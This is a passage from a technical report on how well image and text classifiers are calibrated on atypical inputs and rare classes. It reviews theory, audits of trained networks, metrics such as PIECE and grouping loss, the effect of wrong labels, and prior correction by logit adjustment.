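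4. Rarer groups therefore receive confidences at which the gap is larger. The rarest group needs a separate argument because its vectors have no maximum length.

(The appendix restates the theorem with the inequality reversed, but the proof leads to the version described here.)

The theorem's weakness is how it measures overconfidence. For each input with confidence u, it computes u − P(Y = 1 | confidence = u), then averages this over the inputs in the atypicality group. Because the probability is conditioned only on confidence, it is the accuracy of all inputs with confidence u, not just the rare ones.

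Suppose the model's accuracy at a given confidence is the same for common and rare inputs, with the gaps in the table above. Suppose also that three quarters of common inputs get a confidence of 0.60 and the rest get 0.73, while the proportions are reversed for rare inputs. The average gap is then 0.036 for common inputs and 0.051 for rare ones. Rarity predicts overconfidence here only because rare inputs get the higher confidence more often, so it adds no information once the confidence is known. Xiong and colleagues compare accuracy at equal confidence, so this model has no bias against rare inputs by their definition.

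The second step also restricts the theorem to a narrow range. The growth continues a little beyond a logit of 1, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.73, but −σ″(z) starts to fall at a confidence of 0.79 and zσ′(z) at 0.82. At higher confidences the argument gives the opposite result, because a more extreme confidence then comes with a smaller gap. Requiring a short weight vector keeps most logits inside the range, but it also makes the labels barely predictable. With a true vector of length 0.3, even the ideal predictor would be right only about 56% of the time. Image classifiers work at much higher confidences. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention a case in which more than half of the inputs have a confidence of 92%.

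### Rare inputs at equal confidence

The same model implies a stronger claim, that predictions made with equal confidence are correct less often on rarer inputs. The derivation below is original to this report.

Fix a confidence above 0.5, with logit z, and split the input x into a part along ŵ and a part perpendicular to it.

1. The confidence determines the part along ŵ, whose length is z/‖ŵ‖.
2. By Pythagoras, the perpendicular part has length ρ = √(‖x‖² − z²/‖ŵ‖²). At equal confidence, a longer input therefore has a longer perpendicular part.
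3. The model ignores the perpendicular part, but the true logit depends on it because w and ŵ point in different directions. The true logit is m + ‖w‖ sin θ × ρ × V, where m is the same average as before. V is the cosine of the angle between the perpendicular part of x and that of w. All directions are equally likely, so V is symmetric around 0.
4. For every input whose true logit is m + h, there is an equally likely one at m − h. The larger h is, the lower the average of σ(m + h) and σ(m − h), because the sigmoid is steeper at m − h than at m + h. A longer input has larger values of h, so its true probability is closer to one half.

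With m = 1.65, for instance, the average of the two probabilities is 0.832 for h = 0.4 and 0.811 for h = 0.8.

The model has no information about the perpendicular part of an input. This part is larger in rare inputs, so the truth can differ more from the model's prediction. The differences go in both directions, but on average they make a confident answer less likely to be right.

This derivation holds at every confidence above 0.5 and does not require small weights or a small d/n. It assumes only that ŵ points partly in the right direction and that all directions of x are equally likely. Inputs can also vary more in some directions than in others, as embeddings do. If such inputs are Gaussian, the result holds for the Mahalanobis distance from the centre instead of ‖x‖, because rescaling them to equal variance in every direction does not change the predictions of unpenalised logistic regression.

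It also applies to underconfident models. Suppose a penalty on large weights shortens ŵ to 0.8 without changing the angle. When its confidence is 0.9, the model is then right on about 92% of inputs of ordinary length, so it is underconfident on these common inputs. On the rare inputs that are twice as long, it is right 90% of the time, so it is about calibrated.

### The size of the effect

Gaussian vectors in 1,000 dimensions hardly differ in length, because their squared lengths cluster around 1,000. Their lengths range only from 30.0 at the 1st percentile to 33.3 at the 99th.

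In the example with 20 training examples per dimension, when the model's confidence is 0.9, it is right on 83.1% of inputs whose length is at the 1st percentile and 82.9% of those at the 99th. The unrounded difference is 0.17 percentage points, while the model is overconfident by about 7 points at both lengths. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 390,000 test cases at each length. The effect in Theorem 3.1 is also weak in this setting, since the logit of an input at the 99th percentile is only about 5% larger than that of an input of typical length in the same direction.

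Input lengths vary much more when there are few dimensions. With d = 10 and the same ŵ length and angle, accuracy at a confidence of 0.9 falls from 83.7% for inputs at the 1st percentile of length to 81.9% at the 99th. In 1,000 dimensions, if some inputs were twice as long as usual, the model would be right on about 81% of those with a confidence of 0.9, so it would be overconfident by 9 points instead of 7.

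Theory therefore supports the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size in real networks. Almost no inputs drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian are much rarer than the rest. Real data can have small clusters and long tails, where rarity may matter more, but the assumption that all directions are equally likely also becomes doubtful there.

*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) uses the formula for the gap to correct the model's confidence. The method estimates the angle between ŵ and w from the data and replaces each confidence with the average probability that the formula gives, so 0.90 would become 0.83 in the example. Li and Sur prove that the corrected model is calibrated when n and d grow together. In a test on ResNet-34 embeddings of CIFAR-10 images, with simulated labels and the true angle instead of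 an estimate, the correction reduced ECE from 0.124 to 0.020.

The correction uses only the logit, so it removes the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, but not the difference between common and rare inputs. After the correction, the inputs of twice the usual length would have a confidence of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.81. Removing that remaining gap requires a correction that also uses the input's length.

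Li and Sur also found that their results held in simulations with non-Gaussian inputs, and they sketch why this should be true whenever the coordinates are independent and rarely take extreme values. This supports their result about the average gap, but it doesn't show how the gap changes with rarity. In one simulation, every coordinate was +1 or −1 with equal probability, so all the inputs had the same length and none was rarer than another by that measure.

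### Beyond logistic regression

Yuksekgonul and colleagues list the restriction to logistic regression as a limitation of their paper and leave more general models to future work. Li and Sur outline how their correction could extend to several classes and to two-layer networks. The extension depends on the angles between several true and fitted vectors, and they know of no published estimators for those angles.

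*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) gets somewhat closer to neural networks by analysing classifiers that first pass the input through a layer of random, untrained features. For some of these classifiers, calibration improves over some ranges of model size and worsens over others. The paper leaves out feature learning, the process by which a network shapes its own embedding, though it attributes much of deep networks' success to this process. Feature learning also determines which inputs are rare in the embedding. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) compares the confidence of another linear method, the max-margin classifier, with the true probabilities, but it studies rare classes rather than rare inputs.

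Another line of theory covers neural networks directly, through multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated in many groups at once. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers every group that a network with k nodes could identify from the input and the model's confidence. These groups could include atypical inputs with a confidence near 0.9. The paper proves that a larger network with the lowest possible loss for its size is nearly calibrated in all these groups, except at a limited number of network sizes. If a small network can find a group with a calibration error, adding it to the large network would correct the error and lower the loss. Loss cannot keep falling substantially each time the network grows, so at most sizes no large error of this kind remains.

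This guarantee doesn't rule out overconfidence on rare inputs, because it weakens quickly as groups get smaller. It limits the calibration gap multiplied by the group's share of the population. If the limit is 0.01, the average gap can be at most 0.05 in a group that makes up 20% of the population, but it can be as large as 1, the maximum possible, in a group that makes up 1%. The limit itself may also fail at up to a million network sizes if the groups are those that a 98-node network can identify.

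The theorem also concerns the lowest loss on the whole population, which no training procedure is sure to reach. Błasiok and colleagues warn against taking it as a guarantee that ordinary training produces fair predictions, and they don't prove how many examples would be enough. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) similarly criticises the result as non-constructive because it assumes that an intractable optimisation problem can be solved.

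More recent work studies methods that correct group errors. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) gives the first rates at which one such method, which repeatedly adds small corrections to a model, approaches multicalibration. These rates apply to a deliberate correction, while the theory of rare inputs in ordinary training is still based on logistic regression. A separate theory covers networks that ordinary training has pushed towards high confidence, and it shows that ReLU networks can become almost certain of their answers on inputs extremely far from the data.

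## Audits of trained classifiers on rare inputs

Theory predicts that logistic regression on Gaussian data is slightly less accurate on rare inputs than on common ones at equal confidence. In 2023, two groups looked for the same pattern in trained neural networks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues examined a few image and text classifiers, and Xiong and colleagues tested 504 image classifiers. Both groups found more overconfidence on rare inputs, but their measures differ in how well they separate the effect of rarity from chance and from differences in confidence.

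### Calibration error from typical to atypical inputs

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested three sizes of ResNet on ImageNet and a WideResNet28 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also tested RoBERTa, a language model, on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The classes in these datasets are about equally common, so class atypicality has almost no effect.

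They split each test set into random halves and kept one half for recalibration. They then sorted the other half by the Gaussian atypicality score, cut it into fifths and computed the ECE of each fifth with ten bins. The table gives the averages over 10 random splits, before any recalibration:

| Model and dataset | Most typical fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Least typical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
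| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.029 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.061 | 0.065 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.142 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-100 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.257 | 0.371 |

In every row, the least typical fifth has the highest ECE, but the rise is not always steady. On CIFAR-10, ECE stays below 0.01 for the four most typical fifths and then jumps to 0.142. The pattern also depends on the estimator. When neighbour distance replaces the Gaussian score, ResNet50 has an ECE of 0.029 in each of the first three fifths, then 0.046 and 0.076. The two scores match on the least typical images but differ in how they order the more typical ones.

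The jump on CIFAR-10 probably reflects where the network makes its mistakes. If it is almost always right on typical images, with confidence near 1, its ECE there must be close to 0. The most atypical fifth then contains most of the errors and middling confidences. The network is still miscalibrated on that fifth, but comparing it with the other fifths does not hold confidence constant.

Chance also contributes to ECE. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so dividing one half of it into fifths gives groups of 5,000. If a model is perfectly calibrated on one group and its predictions spread evenly over the ten bins, each bin has 500 predictions. In the bin around 0.75, the measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 0.019, and differs from the true value by 0.015 on average. Averaging these errors over all ten bins gives an ECE of about 0.014. If 60%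 of the predictions fall in the top bin instead, the ECE is about 0.010. A calibrated group of this size can easily have an ECE between 0.01 and 0.02, and ResNet50's 0.021 on typical images is only a little higher.

Sampling error does not explain the 0.078 measured on atypical images. When the real gap in a bin is several times larger than the sampling error, the error is about as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. Sampling error therefore inflates the low values in the table more than the high ones, so the true rise may be steeper than the measured one. The standard errors that Yuksekgonul and colleagues report, about 0.001 for the ImageNet models, understate the uncertainty about new images because all ten splits reuse the same test set.

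ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and the fifths differ in confidence as well as rarity. A second analysis by Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoids both problems. They sorted inputs into a grid by atypicality and confidence, then subtracted accuracy from average confidence in each cell. Among inputs in the same confidence range, accuracy was lower and overconfidence greater for the more atypical ones.

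Confidence can still vary a little within a range. Between 0.8 and 0.9, typical inputs might average 0.87 and atypical ones 0.83. But each cell's accuracy is compared with that cell's own average confidence, so this difference has little effect on the result. It would matter only if overconfidence changed sharply between 0.83 and 0.87. The grid therefore gives stronger evidence than the table does that atypicality helps predict overconfidence beyond what confidence alone predicts.

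### Matching images by confidence

Xiong and colleagues held confidence fixed more tightly, by pairing individual images. They took their 504 models from timm, a public library of trained image classifiers, and used the ImageNet validation set. For each model they proceeded as follows:

1. Sort the images by proximity, divide them into five equal groups and keep the groups with the highest and lowest proximity.
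2. Draw 10,000 images from the high-proximity group and pair each with a low-proximity image of similar confidence.
3. Do the same in reverse, starting with 10,000 low-proximity images.
4. Discard any pair whose confidences differ by more than 0.05.
5. Pool the high-proximity images from all pairs, pool the low-proximity images, and compare the accuracy of the two pools.

The fourth step is necessary because networks are usually more confident on high-proximity images, so some of these have no counterpart in the other group. The difference in accuracy is the bias index:

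bias index = accuracy(high proximity) − accuracy(low proximity)

Suppose both pools have an average confidence of 0.80, and the model is right on 82% of the common images and 76% of the rare ones. The model is underconfident by 0.02 on common images and overconfident by 0.04 on rare ones, so the bias index is 0.06. If its average confidence had been 0.70 on both pools, it would have been underconfident on both, but the bias index would still be 0.06. The index can therefore detect an effect of rarity even in models that are underconfident overall, as Hekler and colleagues found many newer classifiers to be.

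Most models had a bias index above 0. To check whether chance could explain this, Xiong and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two groups by ranking all their values together. Since each prediction is either right or wrong, this amounts to comparing two accuracies. Over 80% of the models had a p-value below 0.05. With 504 tests, about 25 models would fall below that threshold even if none had any bias. The Bonferroni correction reduces such false positives by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0001 here. The p-values of 72% of the models were below this stricter threshold.

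These p-values are somewhat too small because the test treats every entry in a pool as independent, even though many images appear more than once. A fifth of the validation set has at most 10,000 different images, but each pool can have up to 20,000 entries. Most of the result should still hold. To pass the corrected threshold, a difference must be about 3.9 times its standard error, compared with 2 for the ordinary threshold. Such a difference would still pass the ordinary threshold unless the true sampling variance were at least about four times what the test assumes.

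The 504 results are not independent of one another either, because all the models were tested on the same photographs. Wrong labels on the low-proximity photographs, for example, could make hundreds of models look overconfident at once.

The percentages also measure how common the effect is, not how large. With 20,000 images in each pool and an accuracy of about 80%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points is enough to pass the corrected threshold. That difference is small in practice but about nine times the 0.17 points that the logistic model predicted in 1,000 dimensions at a confidence of 0.9. Real networks seem considerably more miscalibrated on rare inputs than that model.

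### Accuracy, architecture and overfitting

Xiong and colleagues found that networks become less confident and less accurate on rarer images (those with lower proximity). Confidence and accuracy fall by different amounts, so the gap between them is larger at low proximity. One of their models, XCiT, looks well calibrated on the whole validation set, but it is overconfident on the tenth of images with the lowest proximity and underconfident on the tenth with the highest.

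More accurate models tended to have a larger bias index. Among the accurate models, the index was higher for transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, than for convolutional networks such as ResNet, which build up an image from local patterns. The models in a public library also differ in size, training data and training method, so this result does not show that the transformer design causes the bias.

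All the models in both audits date from 2023 or earlier. If the trend with accuracy continues, newer models might have an even larger bias.

Temperature scaling, which ignores rarity, hardly changed the bias index. Two more flexible recalibration methods that also ignore rarity did not remove the bias.

A possible cause is overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples better than the general pattern. Accuracy was 31.67 percentage points higher on training images than on validation images at low proximity, but only 0.6 points higher at high proximity. This fits Guo and colleagues' explanation that training itself pushes confidence too high. If the network has memorised a rare training image, its high confidence may carry over to similar new images that it gets wrong.

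But a drop in accuracy produces overconfidence only if confidence drops by less. A network whose accuracy and confidence both fell by 31.67 points on new rare images would be just as well calibrated on them as on its training images. The overfitting result makes the explanation plausible, and the matched comparison provides the evidence that confidence drops too little.

### Errors that cancel

In the earlier example with accuracies of 0.9 on common inputs and 0.5 on rare ones, opposite errors cancel and ECE is 0. To count such errors, Xiong and colleagues proposed the proximity-informed expected calibration error, or PIECE, which compares confidence with accuracy among inputs that share both a confidence p and a proximity d:

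PIECE = average over p and d of |P(prediction is right | confidence = p, proximity = d) − p|

In the example, where every confidence is 0.7 and half the inputs are rare, this is ½ × |0.9 − 0.7| + ½ × |0.5 − 0.7| = 0.2.

PIECE is never smaller than ECE. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let g(p, d) be the accuracy at confidence p and proximity d, minus p.
2. At a fixed confidence p, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies at each proximity, weighted by how many inputs have that proximity. The average of g(p, d) over d is therefore the overall accuracy at p, minus p.
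3. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, because positive and negative terms can cancel only in the first. So |accuracy at p − p| is at most the average of |g(p, d)| over d.
4. Averaging both sides over p gives ECE on the left and PIECE on the right.

PIECE and ECE are equal if, at each confidence level, the calibration errors at all proximities have the same sign. They can therefore be equal even in a model with a strong proximity bias. For example, if a model is overconfident by 0.05 on the common half of inputs and by 0.25 on the rare half at every confidence level, both measures are 0.15. The difference between PIECE and ECE measures how much overconfidence at some proximities cancels underconfidence at others, which is only part of the effect of rarity.

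Xiong and colleagues report both measures for four well-known models. The last two columns are for the same models after multi-isotonic regression, a flexible recalibration method that does not use proximity:

| Model | ECE | PIECE | ECE after recalibration | PIECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeiT | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| ResNet50 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
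| ViT | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.018 |

Before recalibration, PIECE is barely higher than ECE in the two worst-calibrated models, so most of their error has the same sign at every proximity. After recalibration, PIECE is two to four times as high as ECE in all four models. Recalibration seems to have left large errors of opposite sign on common and rare images.

However, much of that difference may be due to chance. PIECE divides the 25,000 test images into 15 groups by confidence and each group into 10 by proximity, so each of the 150 bins holds about 167 images. By the same kind of calculation as for ECE, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a PIECE of roughly 0.01 to 0.02. MLP-Mixer's 0.034 is clearly higher, but the other three values after recalibration are not. The bias index is more reliable because it keeps the sign of each error, so chance errors in opposite directions largely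 cancel.

### Grouping loss

Rarity is only one reason inputs with equal confidence might differ in how likely the model is to be right. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates the total variation from all such reasons, called the grouping loss.

Let s be the model's confidence in its answer, c its accuracy over all inputs with that confidence, and q the true probability that its answer is right for this particular input. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average squared error of the confidence then splits into three parts:

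E(s − y)² = E(s − c)² + E(c − q)² + E(q − y)²

The first part is the calibration loss, which is 0 for a calibrated model. The second is the grouping loss, and the third is randomness that no model could remove. In the cancellation example, the three parts are 0, 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.17, respectively.

The true probability q is unknown for any single input, but the accuracy in a region of similar inputs can be measured. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used a decision tree to divide inputs of similar confidence into regions by their embeddings. They built the tree on half of the data and measured the accuracy in each region on the other half. The variation in accuracy between regions gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, since it leaves out the variation inside each region.

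A direct estimate of this variation is too high when regions are small. If two regions each have 50 images and a true accuracy of 0.7, chance alone produces an estimated grouping loss of 0.0021 on average, as if the true accuracies were about 0.65 and 0.75. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract the amount that chance is expected to add. The audits' ECE and PIECE values are not corrected in this way.

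In a test of 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys, origami and other renditions. After recalibration, for example, ConvNeXt was calibrated on average but strongly overconfident in one part of the embedding space and underconfident in the other. The two parts seemed to differ in how realistic the images were or in the type of rendition. Results were similar on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, but the networks had little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

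The same happened with text. BART, a language model trained to recognise five question topics, had grouping loss on five new topics but no detectable grouping loss on the original five.

The result for ordinary ImageNet limits what we can conclude from the audit of 504 models. Any difference in accuracy between common and rare images at equal confidence adds to the grouping loss, so a large proximity bias should have been visible. A small bias could go unnoticed because grouping loss squares the differences. If accuracy is 2 points above average on half the images and 2 points below on the rest, the grouping loss is only 0.0004, a hundredth of what 20-point deviations would give. The estimate is also a lower bound, and the tree may not have divided the images by rarity. The two studies are consistent if the bias on ordinary photographs is common but small, and much larger differences appear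 on images unlike the training data.

The evidence on architectures is less consistent. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found less grouping loss in ViT, a transformer, than in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, although ViT was slightly more accurate. This is one pair of models on a different dataset, and grouping loss includes more than rarity, but it is a reason to be cautious about the claim that transformers are more prone to the bias.

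### Local calibration

A stricter standard requires calibration around every single input. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, compare a model's probabilities with the class frequencies among nearby inputs:

θ(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x) × yⱼ

Here yⱼ has a 1 for the class of neighbour j and a 0 for every other class. The weights wⱼ(x) add up to 1 and are larger for closer neighbours. A model is locally calibrated with tolerance ε if, for every input, its probabilities differ from θ(x) by at most ε in total.

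Suppose a photograph has three neighbours with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two are dogs and the third is a cat, so the local frequencies are 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". A model that gives "dog" 0.95 and "cat" 0.05 is off by 0.15 on each, or 0.3 in total.

Barbera and colleagues tested several recalibration methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TissueMNIST, a set of medical images. Good overall calibration did not guarantee good local calibration. On CIFAR-10, Dirichlet calibration had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.0037. Their own method, designed for local calibration, had a slightly higher ECE of 0.0048 but the lowest average local error. On the other two datasets, even the best method had a local error of about 0.7 at its worst input.

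Those large errors are weak evidence that networks are miscalibrated on rare inputs. An input in a sparse region may have so few close neighbours that one or two labels determine the estimate of its local label frequencies. Barbera and colleagues also note that such estimates are biased in low-density regions. The nearest neighbours of a rare input can be far away, so their labels may provide little information about it. Local error is therefore hardest to measure for rare inputs. The experiments also used ResNets, a design from 2015, so they do not provide evidence about newer kinds of image classifier.

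### Wrong labels as a rival explanation

Both audits count a prediction as wrong if it differs from the label in the dataset. If unusual images are mislabeled more often, a network could look overconfident on them even when its confidence matches its true accuracy.

Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.9 on both common and rare images and predicts the true class 90% of the time in each group, but the labels are wrong for 2% of the common images and 8% of the rare ones. If the network's errors rarely match the wrong labels, its measured accuracy is about 88.2% on the common images and 82.8% on the rare ones. The bias index is then 0.054, more than three times what a model needed to pass the corrected threshold.

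Ambiguous and mislabelled examples may be more common among atypical inputs. Carlini and colleagues found some among the outliers in their datasets, although this does not show how much more common they are there. Both audits used the original labels, so their results do not distinguish real mistakes from cases where the label was wrong or the photograph had several acceptable labels.

Wrong labels could plausibly explain differences of a few percentage points, including much of the ImageNet evidence. They are a much less plausible explanation for WideResNet28 on CIFAR-100, because more than a third of the labels in the least typical fifth of inputs would have to be wrong to produce an ECE of 0.371 on their own.

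If the same kinds of images are mislabelled in training and testing, an ideal predictor would give the recorded labels of those images a lower probability and would still be calibrated against them. Wrong labels would then produce measured overconfidence only if the network had failed to learn how unreliable the labels of rare images are. That would still be an effect of having few examples, but it would be less harmful in use, because the network's true accuracy would be higher than its measured accuracy. Repeating the matched comparison on images that several people had relabelled would show how much of the bias remains.

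## Experiments with rare classes

The datasets in those audits have about the same number of examples of each class. To study rare classes, researchers need datasets with very unequal class sizes, which they usually make by deleting images from balanced datasets.

### Long-tailed datasets

*Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual benchmarks. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs of each class. Its long-tailed version, CIFAR-100-LT, keeps all 500 in the first class. Each class after that has about 4.5% fewer than the one before, down to 5 in the last, so the ratio between the largest and smallest class is 100 to 1. Milder versions use ratios of 50 to 1 or 10 to 1.

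ImageNet-LT has 115,800 photographs in 1,000 classes, with 5 to 1,280 per class. Places-LT has 184,500 photographs of 365 kinds of scene, with 5 to 4,980 of each. iNaturalist 2018 has 437,500 photographs of 8,142 species and was already imbalanced when collected.

The test sets stay balanced, with the same number of photographs in each class. This gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, but class frequencies then differ between training and testing. Thinning also shrinks the training set. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, CIFAR-100-LT keeps only about 11,000 of the original 50,000 photographs, so a comparison with the full dataset mixes the effect of imbalance with that of having less data.

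### Results by class rarity

Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted the test photographs by how rare their true class was in training and cut them into fifths. The table gives the accuracy and ECE of each fifth before any recalibration:

| Dataset and network | Measure | Most common fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Rarest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, ResNeXt50 | Accuracy | 0.716 | 0.592 | 0.481 | 0.309 | 0.113 |
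| | ECE | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.081 | 0.171 | 0.324 |
| Places365-LT, ResNet152 | Accuracy | 0.492 | 0.387 | 0.317 | 0.218 | 0.081 |
| | ECE | 0.159 | 0.208 | 0.270 | 0.334 | 0.437 |
| CIFAR100-LT, ResNet18 | Accuracy | 0.660 | 0.523 | 0.431 | 0.344 | 0.269 |
| | ECE | 0.138 | 0.235 | 0.295 | 0.381 | 0.403 |
| CIFAR10-LT, ResNet18 | Accuracy | 0.927 | 0.825 | 0.672 | 0.779 | 0.584 |
| | ECE | 0.017 | 0.054 | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.244 |

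These differences are much larger than most of those between typical and atypical inputs. On three of the datasets, ECE rises at every step. On CIFAR10-LT, it falls from 0.152 to 0.098 between the third and fourth fifths, while accuracy rises. CIFAR10-LT has only ten classes, so each fifth contains two, and the result also depends on how hard those two are to recognise.

The network must be overconfident on the rarest fifth of ImageNet-LT, even though ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. In any confidence bin, accuracy can exceed confidence by no more than the accuracy itself, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.113 (the accuracy on this group) of the 0.324 ECE. If every bin was overconfident, the average confidence was 0.113 + 0.324, or about 0.44. The network was therefore less confident on rare classes than on common ones, but its accuracy fell much more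 than its confidence.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute this to the network giving too much probability to common classes. But a network that had learned the training population perfectly would also favour common classes and could produce a similar table.

### Why a perfect model can look overconfident

Suppose 90% of the toads in a region are common toads and 10% are natterjacks. A model has to name the species from photographs so dark that nothing is visible. Its best strategy is to answer "common toad" every time with a confidence of 0.9. It is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated.

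As in Pavlovic's cat example, sorting by true class makes the same model look badly calibrated. It seems overconfident by 0.9 on the natterjacks, where its accuracy is 0, and underconfident by 0.1 on the common toads. Better training could not change this, because the photographs contain no information that distinguishes the two species.

A second problem is that a balanced test set makes the model overconfident even without any sorting. If half the test photographs show natterjacks, the model's accuracy drops to 0.5 while its confidence stays at 0.9, a gap of 0.4. This happens because the model learned the correct frequencies for a population in which natterjacks are rarer.

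The results by class rarity include both effects. The table therefore shows that networks trained on long-tailed data are overconfident on photographs of rare classes in a balanced test, but it does not show that they learned those classes badly.

### True class and predicted class

A user doesn't know the true class of a photograph but can sort photographs by the class the model predicts. If the model predicts "natterjack" with a confidence of 0.7, the user needs to know how often such predictions are right.

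The two ways of sorting can give very different results. Suppose the photographs are now clear enough to show a stripe on 95% of natterjacks, and reflections seem to show one on 5% of common toads. Of 1,000 photographs, 900 show common toads and 100 show natterjacks. A stripe appears on 95 natterjacks and 45 common toads, so a perfect model answers "natterjack" for these 140 photographs with a confidence of 95/140, or 0.679. For the other 860, it answers "common toad" with a confidence of 855/860, or 0.994.

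| Group | Photographs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "natterjack" | 140 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0 |
| Answer "common toad" | 860 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0 |
| True natterjacks | 100 | 0.694 | 0.950 | −0.256 |
| True common toads | 900 | 0.978 | 0.950 | +0.028 |

The model is calibrated when the photographs are grouped by its answers, but it looks underconfident on the rare natterjacks when they are grouped by true species. Grouping by true species can distort the result in either direction. The model looks overconfident on natterjacks when it misses all of them, as it did with the dark photographs, and underconfident when it recognises most of them, as it does here. The ImageNet-LT network missed 89% of the photographs in the rarest fifth, so the distortion probably exaggerates its overconfidence there.

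On a balanced test set, both answers would be right 95% of the time. The model's confidence would then be too high for "common toad" (0.994) and too low for "natterjack" (0.679). A network that has only learned the training frequencies should therefore be overconfident in its common answers rather than its rare ones.

This may explain why Zhong and colleagues write that common classes are more prone to overconfidence than rare ones, when the table by true class suggests the opposite. They base this on the probabilities a network predicted for CIFAR-100-LT, which were mostly near 1 for common classes. High probabilities alone don't show overconfidence, because accuracy is also higher on common classes, but their claim fits what we would expect from the toads. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) similarly finds that answers from common classes dominate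 the confidence levels where most predictions fall, and links this to the worse calibration of networks trained on long-tailed data.

Studies of long-tailed image classifiers usually report accuracy by true class and a single ECE for the whole test set, so there is little direct evidence about rare answers. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* compares a linear classifier's confidence with the true probability instead of sorting by true class. It finds that calibration gets worse as imbalance grows, which suggests that the distortion is not the whole explanation.

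### Prior correction

If class frequencies are the only difference between training and use, Bayes' rule gives the exact correction. For an input x and a class y,

P_train(y | x) = P(x | y) × P_train(y) / P_train(x)

P_use(y | x) = P(x | y) × P_use(y) / P_use(x)

P(x | y) is the same in both lines, because the members of each class look the same and only their number has changed. Dividing the second line by the first gives

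P_use(y | x) = P_train(y | x) × P_use(y) / P_train(y) × constant

The constant depends on x but not on the class, so rescaling the results to add up to 1 removes it. If all classes are equally common in use, the correction divides each probability by the class's frequency in the training data and then rescales.

Suppose the toad photographs are blurry, so that a stripe seems visible on 80% of natterjacks and 20% of common toads. In the training population, a toad that appears striped is a common toad with probability 180/260, or 0.692, and a toad that appears unstriped is a common toad with probability 0.973. The model therefore always answers "common toad". On a balanced test set, its accuracy is 0.5 and its average confidence is 0.83.

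For a striped toad, prior correction divides 0.692 by 0.9 and 0.308 by 0.1, which gives 0.77 and 3.08. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives "natterjack" a probability of 0.8. For a toad without a stripe, "common toad" also gets 0.8. The corrected model is right 80% of the time on the balanced test set, with a confidence of 0.8, so the correction fixes both its accuracy and its calibration.

In terms of logits, dividing by a frequency means subtracting its logarithm:

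new logit of y = z(y) − log P_train(y)

Since class atypicality is −log P_train(y), this adds each class's atypicality score to its logit. In CIFAR-100-LT with a class imbalance of 100 to 1, the rarest class's logit rises by 4.6 relative to the most common class's, which multiplies the odds of the rarest class over the most common one by 100.

*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana et al., 2020) applies this idea to neural networks in two ways. The first corrects a trained network by subtracting τ × log P_train(y) from each logit. With τ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, but that assumes the network's probabilities are correct, so the paper suggests either calibrating the network first or tuning τ. The second adds log P_train(y) to the logits during training only. The network then learns logits that give the probabilities for a balanced population, so they need no later correction.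 Using both would correct for the same difference twice.

They report the percentage of errors averaged over classes:

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Adjustment after training, τ = 1 | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Adjustment after training, best τ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Adjustment during training | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

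Prior correction helps on every dataset, but most of the errors remain. If a network's probabilities were right for the training population, τ = 1 would give the fewest errors. On CIFAR-10-LT, tuning τ (third row) lowered the error rate by another 3.5 percentage points, so that network was probably miscalibrated even before the class frequencies changed. Tuning made little difference on the other datasets.

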